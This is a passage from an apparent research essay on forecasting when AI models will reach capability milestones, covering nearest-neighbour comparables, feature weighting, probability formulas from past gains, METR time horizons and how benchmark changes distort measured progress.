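*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* includes a nearest-neighbour method of this kind for estimating a model's missing scores. It measures the distance between two models using the benchmarks they share, if there are at least three, and then averages the neighbours' scores on the missing benchmark. Its typical error was about 9.3% of the true score, compared with 15.6% for predicting the benchmark's average. The best method that covered every gap had an error of 7.8%. It used *matrix completion*, which fills in a table by assuming that a few underlying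 factors generate all the scores. Nearest neighbours therefore achieved about four-fifths of matrix completion's improvement over the benchmark average, with a much simpler calculation. The researchers tried 3, 5, 7 and 10 neighbours, and tuning selected 10 for some versions of the method, which suggests that averaging over more models helped even though the added models were less similar.

### Which features to use

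The table lists some features that might help to match model lines and how much of each the public can see.

| Feature | What it describes | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability profile | Scores on a range of benchmarks | Yes, with many gaps |
| Training compute | Operations used in training | Estimates for many open-weight models, few for closed ones |
| Training data | Amount and mixture | The amount for some open-weight models, the mixture rarely |
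| Size | Number of parameters | Mostly for open-weight models |
| Post-training | Later training, for example to follow instructions or to reason | Usually only the broad type |
| Inference budget | Computing used per answer | Often a setting such as "high", rarely the amount |
| Developer | Who made the model | Yes |
| Release date | When it came out | Yes |

Only 25 of the 84 models in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* have a disclosed size, and only 23.3% of the possible combinations of model and benchmark have a score. Handling these gaps carelessly can create false matches. *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* entered missing design details as zero. In a distance formula, that would make two closed models look alike because neither developer had disclosed anything. It is safer to compare each pair of models on the features recorded for both, though different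 pairs are then compared on different features.

Some features also duplicate information in others. Ruan and colleagues estimated training compute as six times the number of parameters times the amount of training data. The logarithm of compute is then the sum of the logarithms of the other two plus a constant, so using all three counts the same information twice. The baseball system ZiPS handles overlapping statistics with Mahalanobis distance, but the standard formula fails when one feature is an exact combination of others. The simplest remedy is to drop one of the three features. Whichever two remain, models trained with the same compute can still perform differently, because some developers use it more efficiently.

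Benchmarks overlap too. In the 84-model data, two factors explain more than 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they share. The first is overall strength, and the second separates models that are relatively good at coding and long documents from those that are relatively good at competition maths and web research. A forecaster could therefore replace dozens of scores with these two factors, which helps a lot when there are few past cases.

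Having the same developer is a weaker sign that two models are similar than one might expect. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) fitted a line that predicts a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from its score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Google's models averaged 5.5 points above the line and Anthropic's averaged 6.9 below it, so Anthropic's models did worse on science than their coding scores predicted. Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, landed 2.9 points above the line, so a forecaster who expected it to lean towards coding because Anthropic made it would have misjudged it.

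*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* tested the question more directly by removing all other models from the same developer before predicting a model's scores. The loss of accuracy narrowly missed the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance on one measure and missed it by a wide margin on the other. Removing the models with the most similar scores, regardless of developer, clearly made the predictions worse. A model's score profile is therefore more useful than its developer for choosing similar models, though the developer may still carry some information.

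### Old enough to have a future

Matching on overall strength is harder for AI models than for baseball players. The past models closest in ability to today's best are the other leading models of the last few months, but a comparable is useful only if we already know how its successors scored over the next 12 months. Strength therefore has to be measured relative to other models of the time, such as by a model's lead over its best rival when it came out. PECOTA similarly adjusted players' statistics for the league they played in.

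Models released further apart in time are less similar. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates a new model's ability by having older models judge it in pairwise comparisons with reference models. For models from early 2026, the error on science tasks was 0.25 with reference models from late 2025, 0.47 with those from early 2025, and 10.39 with those from 2023. Accuracy also fell when the researchers used newer models to predict older ones, so the newer models' greater ability doesn't explain all of the increase in error.

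By early 2026, only models from early 2025 or before had a full year of successors, and the study's error had already nearly doubled at a one-year gap. The study predicted ability rather than later gains, and relative features might stay accurate for longer than direct comparisons do. Still, a forecaster who wants to look further ahead has to use older and probably worse matches.

### How the weights change the match

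An invented example shows how much the choice of comparable depends on the feature weights. Suppose a new model line has three possible comparables, A, B and C. For each, the table gives its standardised difference from the new line on three features, all measured relative to rivals at the time, and the number of points it gained over the following year.

| Past line | Strength | Lean | Training compute | Gain over the next year |
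|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 6 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 14 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 9 |

If every feature has a weight of 1, the distances are 1.06 for A, 0.99 for B and 1.69 for C, so B is the nearest neighbour. A forecaster who thinks strength matters most might raise its weight to 3, which changes the distances to 1.10, 1.61 and 1.83 and makes A the nearest. If the new model's developer keeps its training compute secret, the forecaster has to drop that feature. With the other two weighted equally, the distances are 1.02, 0.91 and 0.78, so C is the nearest. A forecast from the single nearest neighbour would be 14, 6 or 9 points, depending only on the weights.

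Using all three neighbours, with similarity scores of 1/d, gives forecasts of 9.9, 9.2 and 9.8 points. These are much more stable, but also close to 9.7, the plain average of the three gains. With so many neighbours relative to the number of past cases, the matching has almost no effect.

The weights should therefore come from evidence. A forecaster could try different sets on past cases and keep the one that would have predicted their gains best, but with three weights and only a few dozen lines, a set could easily fit well by chance. Studies of existing models offer some guidance on which kinds of similarity matter.

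### Do similar models score alike?

*Collaborative filtering*, the method borrowed from online shops, gave some of the early evidence. *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* gathered 56% of the possible scores for 72 models on 29 tasks and held some back to predict. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average error was 9.5 points for a basic version and 8.9 for one using a neural network. Adding task details and 12 facts about each model's design reduced it to 7.9. A version using only those details and facts had an average error of 8.6.

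Some of these seemingly large errors came from the published scores themselves, which often differed for the same model on the same task, typically by up to 10 points. The researchers also estimated how much each design fact contributed. The important ones included the amount of training data, the model's size and family, how much text it can consider at once, and the batch size, which is the amount of data it processes in each training step. Frontier developers seldom publish the batch size.

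*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* used 105 models derived from Qwen 2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to predict the results of 18 others from the same base. Combining matrix completion with *lineage*, the record of each model's parents, gave a correlation of 0.719. A neural network that used design facts reached 0.460, and averaging a model's relatives gave 0.367. These figures are rough because there were only 18 test models. The usual 95% range for a correlation of 0.719 would be about 0.38 to 0.89.

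The researchers then ran a larger test on a mixed set of 2,934 models, holding back 200 for testing. The correlation fell to 0.579 for the combined method and to 0.256 for the design facts, but rose to 0.523 for averaging relatives. In a varied population, knowing a model's parents was much more useful than knowing its general type and size.

How much a model inherits depends on the ability. Among the Qwen models, averaging relatives' scores gave a correlation of 0.612 on MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, but only 0.175 on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Further training apparently changes instruction following much more than multistep reasoning. A forecaster interested in long software projects would want to know whether they are more like MuSR or IFEval. Lineage is also a closer relationship in this study than in a model line, because every child model started from its parents'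 weights. Outsiders often can't tell whether a new frontier model started from its predecessor's.

Ruan and colleagues looked for similarity across whole model families, such as the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models in 21 families and found that a single factor explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three factors explained about 97%. Within each family, capability rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, but the families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute.

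The researchers then used 47 smaller models to predict how 30 larger ones would do on tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly, such as unscrambling words. Predictions from the capability factors were much more accurate than predictions from compute or size. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 more models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas still predicted performance well. These results favour matching models from different developers by measured capability rather than raw compute.

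Similar descriptions are much less useful than similar results. In *Look Before You Leap*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 2,290 published results and tried to predict each score from a written description of the experiment, with the dataset's name and the results removed. On experiments from 2025, a nearest-neighbour method that matched descriptions by meaning had an average error of 21.2 points, compared with 23.0 for guessing the overall average. GPT-5 reduced the error to 14.6 by reasoning about what each description implied.

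Zhong, Yi and Ye (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models via Collaborative Filtering*, found a similar contrast in a small experiment. They sorted test questions into groups and used one question from each group to estimate a model's full score. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.210 when they grouped questions by meaning and 0.035 when they grouped them by how past models had answered. Forecasters who rely on comparable models should likewise be wary of matching two models because their announcements sound alike.

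*CollabEval* (2026) rests on the hypothesis that related models' scores are highly correlated. It uses other models' results to estimate how a new model would do on questions it hasn't been tested on, then corrects those estimates for bias. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) compares models' answers as well as their scores. Combined with matrix completion, this reduced the error in estimating missing scores by up to 28%. Two models with equal scores can give quite different answers, so stored answers might also help distinguish models that are truly comparable from those that are only superficially so.

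### Filling a gap and forecasting a gain

Most of this evidence comes from filling in missing scores for existing models. Forecasting a successor's gain is harder because the successor has no scores.

The way researchers hold out data can hide the difference between estimating existing models' scores and forecasting those of future models. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) divides the models in each dataset into ten groups and predicts each group from the other nine. It therefore predicts some models using data from newer ones, which a forecaster would not have. This is a fair way to test whether the method can save money on evaluations, but it provides little evidence of how well the method would forecast future models.

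*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* includes a stricter test, in which the researchers predicted the scores of 27 models using only data from earlier models and a few of each new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one of the new model's scores, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten. Part of this improvement comes from counting every revealed score as a prediction with no error. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores, so revealing ten made nearly half of its "predictions" perfect. Because the method needs some results from the new model, it can't forecast the scores of a model that doesn't exist yet.

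In the collaborative filtering study, the method had a higher squared error than a standard formula based on scale when it was applied to larger models with no results at all. Once it had the new model's results on two tasks, it did better than the formula. The advantage of Li and Liu's forecast of a large training run also came from the run's early record. In both cases, the past models were most useful for interpreting the new model's first results.

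Ruan and colleagues came closer to forecasting, since they predicted stronger models from weaker ones, but they still needed the stronger model's scores on standard benchmarks to predict its results on harder tasks. Their finding about compute suggests that a forecaster could do without those scores if a developer's next model belongs to the same family and its training compute is known, because the family's trend would then give its likely capability. However, the families in the study mostly consist of different sizes of one design, and a successor a year later may use a new design and new training methods.

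Gains are also harder to predict than scores for a statistical reason. Benchmark results depend mainly on a model's overall strength, so a method can predict scores well by recognising that a strong model will score highly on nearly every benchmark. Subtracting one model's score from its successor's removes most of that signal but leaves the errors from both. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. That is small when scores range from 10 to 90, but it is more than half of an 8-point gain.

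Two model lines can have the same strength, lean and compute, but one can improve twice as fast because its developer has found a better training method. None of these studies tested whether similarity predicts gains. Such a test would pair up past model lines, measure how similar each pair was at the time, and check whether the more similar pairs went on to make more similar gains.

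## Turning the comparables' later gains into a dated probability

Suppose that similar model lines go on to make similar gains. A forecaster must then turn a list of comparables, each with a weight and a record of its successors' scores, into the probability that a milestone arrives by a given date. Simply averaging the successors' scores fails for leading models.

### Adding gains to the present score

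A forecaster who takes a weighted average of past models' scores will never predict a new record, because a weighted average can't exceed the highest number in it. The newest leading model has beaten every earlier score, so its neighbours all scored lower. Their successors' scores can equal the current record but not exceed it, so averaging those doesn't solve the problem.

Martínez and Frías (2026), in *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees*, measured how this limit affects forecasts in other fields. A regression tree sorts past cases into groups and predicts the average of the matching group, so, like the nearest-neighbour method, it cannot predict a value higher than any in its past cases. On an invented series that rose steadily, the tree forecast 18 for each of the next eight periods. The researchers then forecast 23,000 real yearly series six years ahead.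 In about 76% of them, the later values went outside the earlier range.

The tree's average error was 7.9 times the typical error from repeating the previous year's value on the earlier data. Subtracting each case's recent average before fitting the tree, then adding the new case's average back to the forecast, cut this ratio to 3.4. Forecasting changes between years instead cut it from 7.9 to 4.0. *Applying k-nearest neighbors to time series forecasting* (2021) recommends this method for nearest neighbours.

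For AI models, the equivalent is to average the comparables' gains and add the result to the new model's score. If *g* is the amount by which a comparable's successors improved on it over the chosen period, then:

forecast = present score + (*w*₁*g*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

Weather forecasters use a similar fix with the analog ensemble, a method from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research that finds the past forecasts most like today's and predicts from the weather that followed them. Alessandrini, Delle Monache and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Analog Ensemble Wind Power Forecasts for Rare Events*, report that the method predicts too little wind on the windiest days, and that the shortfall grows as the event gets rarer. To correct this, they add the difference between today's forecast and the average of the matched forecasts to each past observation. If today's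 forecast is 20 metres per second and the matched ones averaged 16, each past observation goes up by 4. *Improving the analog ensemble wind speed forecasts for rare events* (2019) reports that the correction significantly reduced the bias in a test at more than 500 US stations.

The correction assumes that observed wind rises linearly with forecast wind. The power a turbine produces doesn't follow a linear relationship, so Alessandrini and colleagues use the turbine's power curve to calculate the adjustment for wind power. Forecasts of AI gains depend on a similar assumption of linearity.

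### Do gains depend on the level reached?

Adding old gains to a new score assumes that the size of a gain doesn't depend on the starting level. Under that assumption, a model line whose time horizon grew from 3 minutes to 30 minutes would be a fair guide to whether another line can go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that difficulty for AI barely rises with length among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. A line of models could therefore go from a time horizon of 4 minutes to 15, almost two doublings, while improving only slightly on tasks of any length. A forecaster who used that line as a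 comparable for a model at 4 hours would be assuming that the new model's doublings will be just as easy.

One solution is to measure gains in estimated ability instead of task length. Nguyen and Fithian give each model a single ability number, which determines its chance of success on a task of given difficulty. After rescaling, these numbers almost exactly matched METR's published time horizons for leading models (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and did so better than the researchers' own corrected horizons. METR's figures may therefore be slightly wrong as task lengths but still work well as an ability scale, which is what forecasters need to compare gains. The match covers only the existing tasks, the longest of which takes about 30 hours, and difficulty could rise more slowly or more quickly with length beyond that.

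A forecaster can also adjust each comparable for its distance from the new case. *DNNR* (Nader, Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) estimates how the outcome changes around each neighbour and uses that slope to correct the neighbour's value before averaging. The method did about as well as leading machine-learning methods on more than 250 datasets. With only a few dozen model lines, though, a forecaster would struggle to estimate the slopes.

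### The probability formula

An average gain doesn't give a probability. For that, the forecaster asks which comparables improved enough to close the new model's gap to the milestone. If *G* is the gap and *gᵢ*(*T*) is the gain of comparable *i* over a period *T*, then:

P(milestone by *T*) = (sum of *wᵢ* for comparables with *gᵢ*(*T*) ≥ *G*) / (sum of all *wᵢ*)

For example, suppose an invented model has a 4-hour time horizon and the milestone is 32 hours. The horizon has to double three times, so *G* is 3. The table lists five invented comparables, and its last column assumes that each would have kept improving at the same rate.

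| Comparable | Weight | Doublings gained in 12 months | Months to gain three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1.5 | 24.0 |
| B | 0.25 | 1.9 | 18.9 |
| C | 0.20 | 2.4 | 15.0 |
| D | 0.15 | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| E | 0.10 | 3.6 | 10.0 |

The weighted mean gain is 2.2 doublings, which would take the model to about 18 hours in a year. Only E gained at least three doublings in 12 months, so the probability of reaching 32 hours by then is 10%. That probability rises to 25% by 13 months, 45% by 15 months and 70% by 19 months, so the weighted median arrival is about 19 months away.

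Dividing the gap by the mean gain would give 16.5 months, which is too early for a median. The probability of arrival by then is only 45%, because slow comparables delay arrival more than fast ones hasten it.

The invented gains are realistic in size. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimates that METR's time horizons doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. That is 1.7, 2.0 and 2.7 doublings a year.

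The formula's probabilities are too extreme at both ends. It gives a 0% chance of arrival before month 10 and a 100% chance by month 24, because a forecast made from past gains can't go beyond the largest or smallest of them. The earlier ceiling on scores now applies to gains. Some rainfall forecasting methods have the same problem, since they can't predict more rain than their past data contains. *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting* (2017) adds a tail of heavier rain to such forecasts, which improves their predictions of extreme events. An AI forecaster could replace each comparable's gain with a bell curve centred on it. If each curve has a standard deviation of half a doubling, the 12-month probability in the example rises from 10% to 17%.

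### If the rate changes

The dates after month 12 assume constant rates, and the whole forecast assumes that the new model's successors will improve about as fast as the comparables' did. There is recent evidence against this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

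If the five comparables came from the slower period, multiplying their gains by 1.3 would raise the 12-month probability from 10% to 45%, and doubling them would raise it to 100%. Few other choices in the method affect the result as much. The right multiplier is hard for people outside Anthropic to choose, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the main conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

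A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, shows how quickly such an estimate can go out of date. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest measured time horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, and that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The next month, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

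### Scores that stop at 100%

Most benchmark scores, unlike time horizons, have an upper limit. If a comparable's score rose from 50% to 70% in a year, adding that 20-point gain to a new model's 85% would give an impossible 105%.

Measuring gains in log-odds, the logit scale already used for measuring similarity, keeps the forecast below 100% however large the gain. The comparable's odds of answering a question correctly rose from 50:50 to 70:30, a factor of 2.33. The new model's odds are 85:15, or 5.67. Multiplying them by 2.33 gives odds of 13.2, which is a score of 93%.

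Log-odds also suit gains measured in doublings of time horizon. In Nguyen and Fithian's simple baseline model, each doubling raises an AI model's log-odds of success by the same amount on every task, so multiplying the number of doublings by a constant gives the gain in log-odds.

Real benchmarks don't follow this rule exactly. If half the questions are easy and half are extremely hard, a model's score can stay near 50% for a long time while its ability improves. Also, if 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores about 95%. Using 95% as the formula's upper limit lowers the forecast in the example from 93% to 91%, and a milestone of 96% becomes practically unreachable.

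### Comparables with less than a year of successors

The most recent models are often the best matches, but their successors' results are incomplete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May. By December 2026, none of them had been out for a full year.

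Suppose the forecaster in the earlier example finds a sixth comparable, which came out six months ago and whose successors have already gained 2 doublings. It is a good match, so it gets a quarter of the total weight, and the other five share the rest in their old proportions. The 12-month probability then depends on how the forecaster treats the missing six months:

| Treatment of the sixth comparable | Probability within 12 months |
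|---|---|
| Leave it out | 10% |
| Treat its gain so far as its gain for the whole year | 7.5% |
| Assume it keeps improving at the same rate | 32.5% |

Treating a half-year's gain as a full year's is a mistake. Leaving the comparable out is safer, but it discards the newest evidence and predicts milestones too late if progress is speeding up. Assuming a constant rate uses that evidence, but a short record can be misleading because models improve in jumps. For example, Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and raised the measured horizon from about 5 hours to about 12. At that rate, the horizon would double six times a year, more than twice Greenblatt's figure for 2025.

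Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends before every patient has recovered or died. Their standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts each patient until that patient's record ends, then drops them from the calculation. If the older comparables improved at steady rates, none of them gained three doublings within six months, so the sixth comparable would drop out before it could affect the result, leaving the forecast at 10%. The method assumes that recent cases will eventually do about as well as older ones, which is doubtful when the rate of progress is changing.

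Comparing all six over the same six months may be better. If their rates were steady, the older comparables gained between 0.75 and 1.8 doublings in that time, so the newest has outpaced all of them. This is a reason to give more weight to the faster comparables, though it isn't enough to establish a new rate.

When a developer stops releasing models, its record is complete, with no further gain. The forecaster should keep that record, because dropping it would leave only the developers that kept going, much as PECOTA's later forecasts for prospects followed only the players who had kept their jobs.

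### An uncertain starting score

The gap to the milestone depends on the new model's present score, which is often poorly measured. Cotra gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, so the model could have been well short of the 32-hour milestone or already past it.

Some of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. In a study of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) found that leaving out tasks with public solutions reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. If the model's successors improved like the five invented comparables, the chance that one would reach 32 hours within a year would be 100% starting from the higher figure and 45% starting from the lower one.

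The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR changed all of the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better. They produced a steeper curve, which crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

Some of these errors affect gains less than levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all wrong in the same way. Such an error would cancel out of the comparables' gains but still change the gap to a fixed milestone by 1.2 doublings. At 2.2 doublings a year, that moves the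 arrival date by six or seven months.

If the starting score is uncertain, the forecaster can run the formula from several plausible scores and average the results. Suppose the invented model's horizon has a 50% chance of being 4 hours, a 25% chance of being 2 hours and a 25% chance of being 8 hours. Averaging raises the 12-month probability from 10% to 16% and lowers the 24-month probability from 100% to 86%, because uncertainty about the start makes both early and late arrivals more likely.

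The spread of the comparables' measured gains already includes some measurement error, because their starting scores were uncertain too. To avoid counting that error twice, the forecaster should add only the amount by which the new model's score is less certain than theirs were. PECOTA's ranges were too narrow partly because it made no such addition. A leading model will usually need this addition, because few tasks are hard enough to test it. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks that January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities had become harder to measure.

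### Milestones no model has approached

Comparables are less useful when the milestone is far beyond anything a past model has done. From a 4-hour horizon, a 160-hour milestone is 5.3 doublings away. At constant rates, the five comparables give a weighted median arrival of about 34 months, but the forecaster has observed each of them for only 12 months. If every model so far has scored zero on a task, there are no gains to use.

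Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that past performance is often the better guide for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks that AI can't do, or does very badly, Erdil recommends reasoning from the task's difficulty and the resources it requires.

The argument draws on earlier forecasters who expected future AI to be a better version of the AI they knew. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne argued that automation would depend on programmers' ability to write rules for every contingency, but deep learning made that unnecessary for many tasks. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do at the time. It didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions, all prominent abilities by 2025. Comparables from 2016 would have missed these too, because nobody was recording scores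 on abilities that didn't yet exist.

Erdil starts instead from the human brain, which proves that a system with limited resources can do any task people can do. By Erdil's estimates, the following would be enough for an AI system to match it:

- About 10¹⁵ operations a second to run
- About 10²⁴ operations to train
- As much training data as a person takes in while learning
- A learning algorithm smaller than 100 megabytes, which evolution found using less than 10⁴⁵ operations

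For most tasks, developers could already meet every condition except having the algorithm, so the forecast depended on how much more computing they would need to find one. Erdil assumed that the total computing needed was equally likely to fall at any power of ten between the amount already used and 10⁴⁵ operations. If developers had used 10³⁰, 15 powers of ten remained. A thousandfold increase by the end of the decade would cover three of them, giving a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2030. Erdil halved this to 10% in case the model was wrong, then argued that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

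This is a good argument against assigning a negligible probability to something just because no model has come close to it. The 20% is much less secure because it depends on an assumed distribution, and changing that distribution's upper limit has a large effect. If the search needed at most 10³⁶ operations, the same calculation would give 50%.

Judgements of difficulty also need calibrating against how often similar judgements have been right. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists median forecasts from a 2016 survey of AI researchers. They expected AI to sort unfamiliar objects into classes by about mid-2020, and it did so in 2021. They expected it to transcribe accented speech as well as a person by 2026, and it did so in 2022. But they didn't expect AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, until 2051, or to prove theorems worthy of top journals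 until 2066, and it had done both by 2026.

The survey doesn't show how the researchers arrived at their dates, so it doesn't directly test Erdil's method. Erdil expected scientific reasoning to be easier to automate than it looked, because evolution has given people much better algorithms for seeing and moving than for doing science. The mathematical results support that view of which tasks come first, but they don't show that the method can predict when those tasks will be automated.

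A forecaster could test the method by applying it to abilities that AI has already gained, using only what people knew beforehand. Kahneman and Tversky's correction requires a record of such tests. Perhaps the most famous forecast based on the brain's computing power is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029.

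## When the benchmark changes

A forecaster can add a comparable past model's gain to a new model's score only if both are on the same scale and a unit of that scale means about the same amount of progress at every level. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability meets the second condition, whereas temperature does, because one more degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter.

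This is a serious problem for anyone asking whether AI progress as a whole is speeding up. Forecasting from comparable models requires less of the scale. Because the milestone is itself a score, the scale doesn't have to measure a true quantity of capability, as long as gains on it carry over from old model lines to new ones. But the scale does have to stay the same from the comparable's first score to the milestone. That can take several years, and many benchmarks don't last that long.

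### How a record of gains breaks

A benchmark *saturates* when the best models solve nearly everything in it. The results then depend heavily on the few remaining failures and on small choices in the analysis. In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted its time-horizon curves. The fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. If a fix lowers a successor's horizon by 20% and leaves its predecessor's unchanged, the measured gain between them shrinks by about a third of a doubling.

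Evaluators also revise their tasks. When METR replaced version 1.0 of its time horizons with version 1.1 in January 2026, the estimate for a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 4.0 doublings on the old version and 5.9 on the new one. Combining GPT-4's old estimate with GPT-5's new one gives 4.7 doublings, which is wrong for both versions.

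*Contamination* occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data, so that the model can recall a solution instead of working it out. When METR left out tasks with public solutions, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7. Contamination may explain the drop, but tasks with public solutions may also just be easier for AI. If contamination was the cause, it had added about three-quarters of a doubling to the model's apparent progress.

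A model working on a long task also needs software that gives it tools and returns the results. When METR revised its tasks, it also moved its tests from its own platform, Vivaria, to Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute. On the original tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 to 164. Most of the differences between platforms could be chance. Only o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly differently, both doing better under Vivaria, and on the new tasks o3's horizons were almost equal, at 116 and 119 minutes. The change of platform therefore seems to have mattered much less than the change of tasks. However, METR chooses and adjusts the agent software for each model before testing it, so a gain from one model to another can partly reflect better software.

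The computing budget for each answer can also distort gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a capability of 2.22 with a reasoning budget of 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released three months later, gets 2.26 with a budget of 16,000. The gain of 0.04 units is less than a month of progress at the frontier's usual pace of 0.55 a year. METR's version 1.1 puts the same models at 60 and 101 minutes, a gain of three-quarters of a doubling, which takes about three months at the usual rate. The smaller budget may have hidden some of Opus 4's improvement, but METR's tasks are mostly software, and Opus 4 may have improved more on software than on other things. If Opus 4 had been given the larger budget and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the smaller one, the gain could have looked too large.

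### One scale from many benchmarks

One repair is to estimate a common scale from benchmarks that overlap. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, five researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind gave each model a single capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The predicted score is:

score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. The slope depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty.

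For example, the fitted capabilities of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are 2.09 and 2.65. On WinoGrande, an old test of common sense with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the formula predicts scores of 89% and 93%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.4 and a slope of 2, it predicts 35% and 62%. The same 0.56-unit improvement on the common scale therefore raises the predicted score by 4 points on WinoGrande and 27 on the hypothetical benchmark.

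Two models' capabilities can be compared even if the models were never tested on the same benchmark. If an old model and a middling one were both tested on an easy benchmark, and the middling model and a new one were both tested on a hard benchmark, the old and new models can be compared through the middling one. The dataset has 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than one in five of the possible combinations. To keep enough overlap, it excludes any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent setup. Others came from outside sources that often used different agent software for different models.

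The researchers fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The scores alone don't determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. For instance, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave every prediction unchanged. They therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, and measured everything else relative to it.

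The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same approach to data that Epoch AI keeps updating, and rescales the numbers to make them easier to read. The rates of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models are measured on this index. Rescaling doesn't affect a comparables forecast, because it multiplies every gain and the gap to the milestone by the same constant. Updating can affect the forecast, because new scores can change the estimates for old models. A *backtest*, which tries a method on past data only and scores it against what followed, should therefore refit the scale using only the scores that existed at the time, so that later results don't leak into the forecast.

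The single scale fits the scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the predictions explain 71% of the variation on average. Capability also predicts METR's time horizons, with an R² of 0.85, through the formula:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

This formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of 181 minutes, between METR's old and new figures. One unit of capability corresponds to 5.3 doublings of the horizon, so the frontier's gain of 0.55 units a year comes to about 2.9 doublings a year.

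The scale is least reliable for the hardest benchmarks, where forecasters most need it. Nearly all models do badly on the newest benchmarks, and you can't tell from a score close to zero whether a test is hard or extremely hard. The researchers think they have probably overestimated how hard these benchmarks are. The scale also depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on every model's estimated capability.

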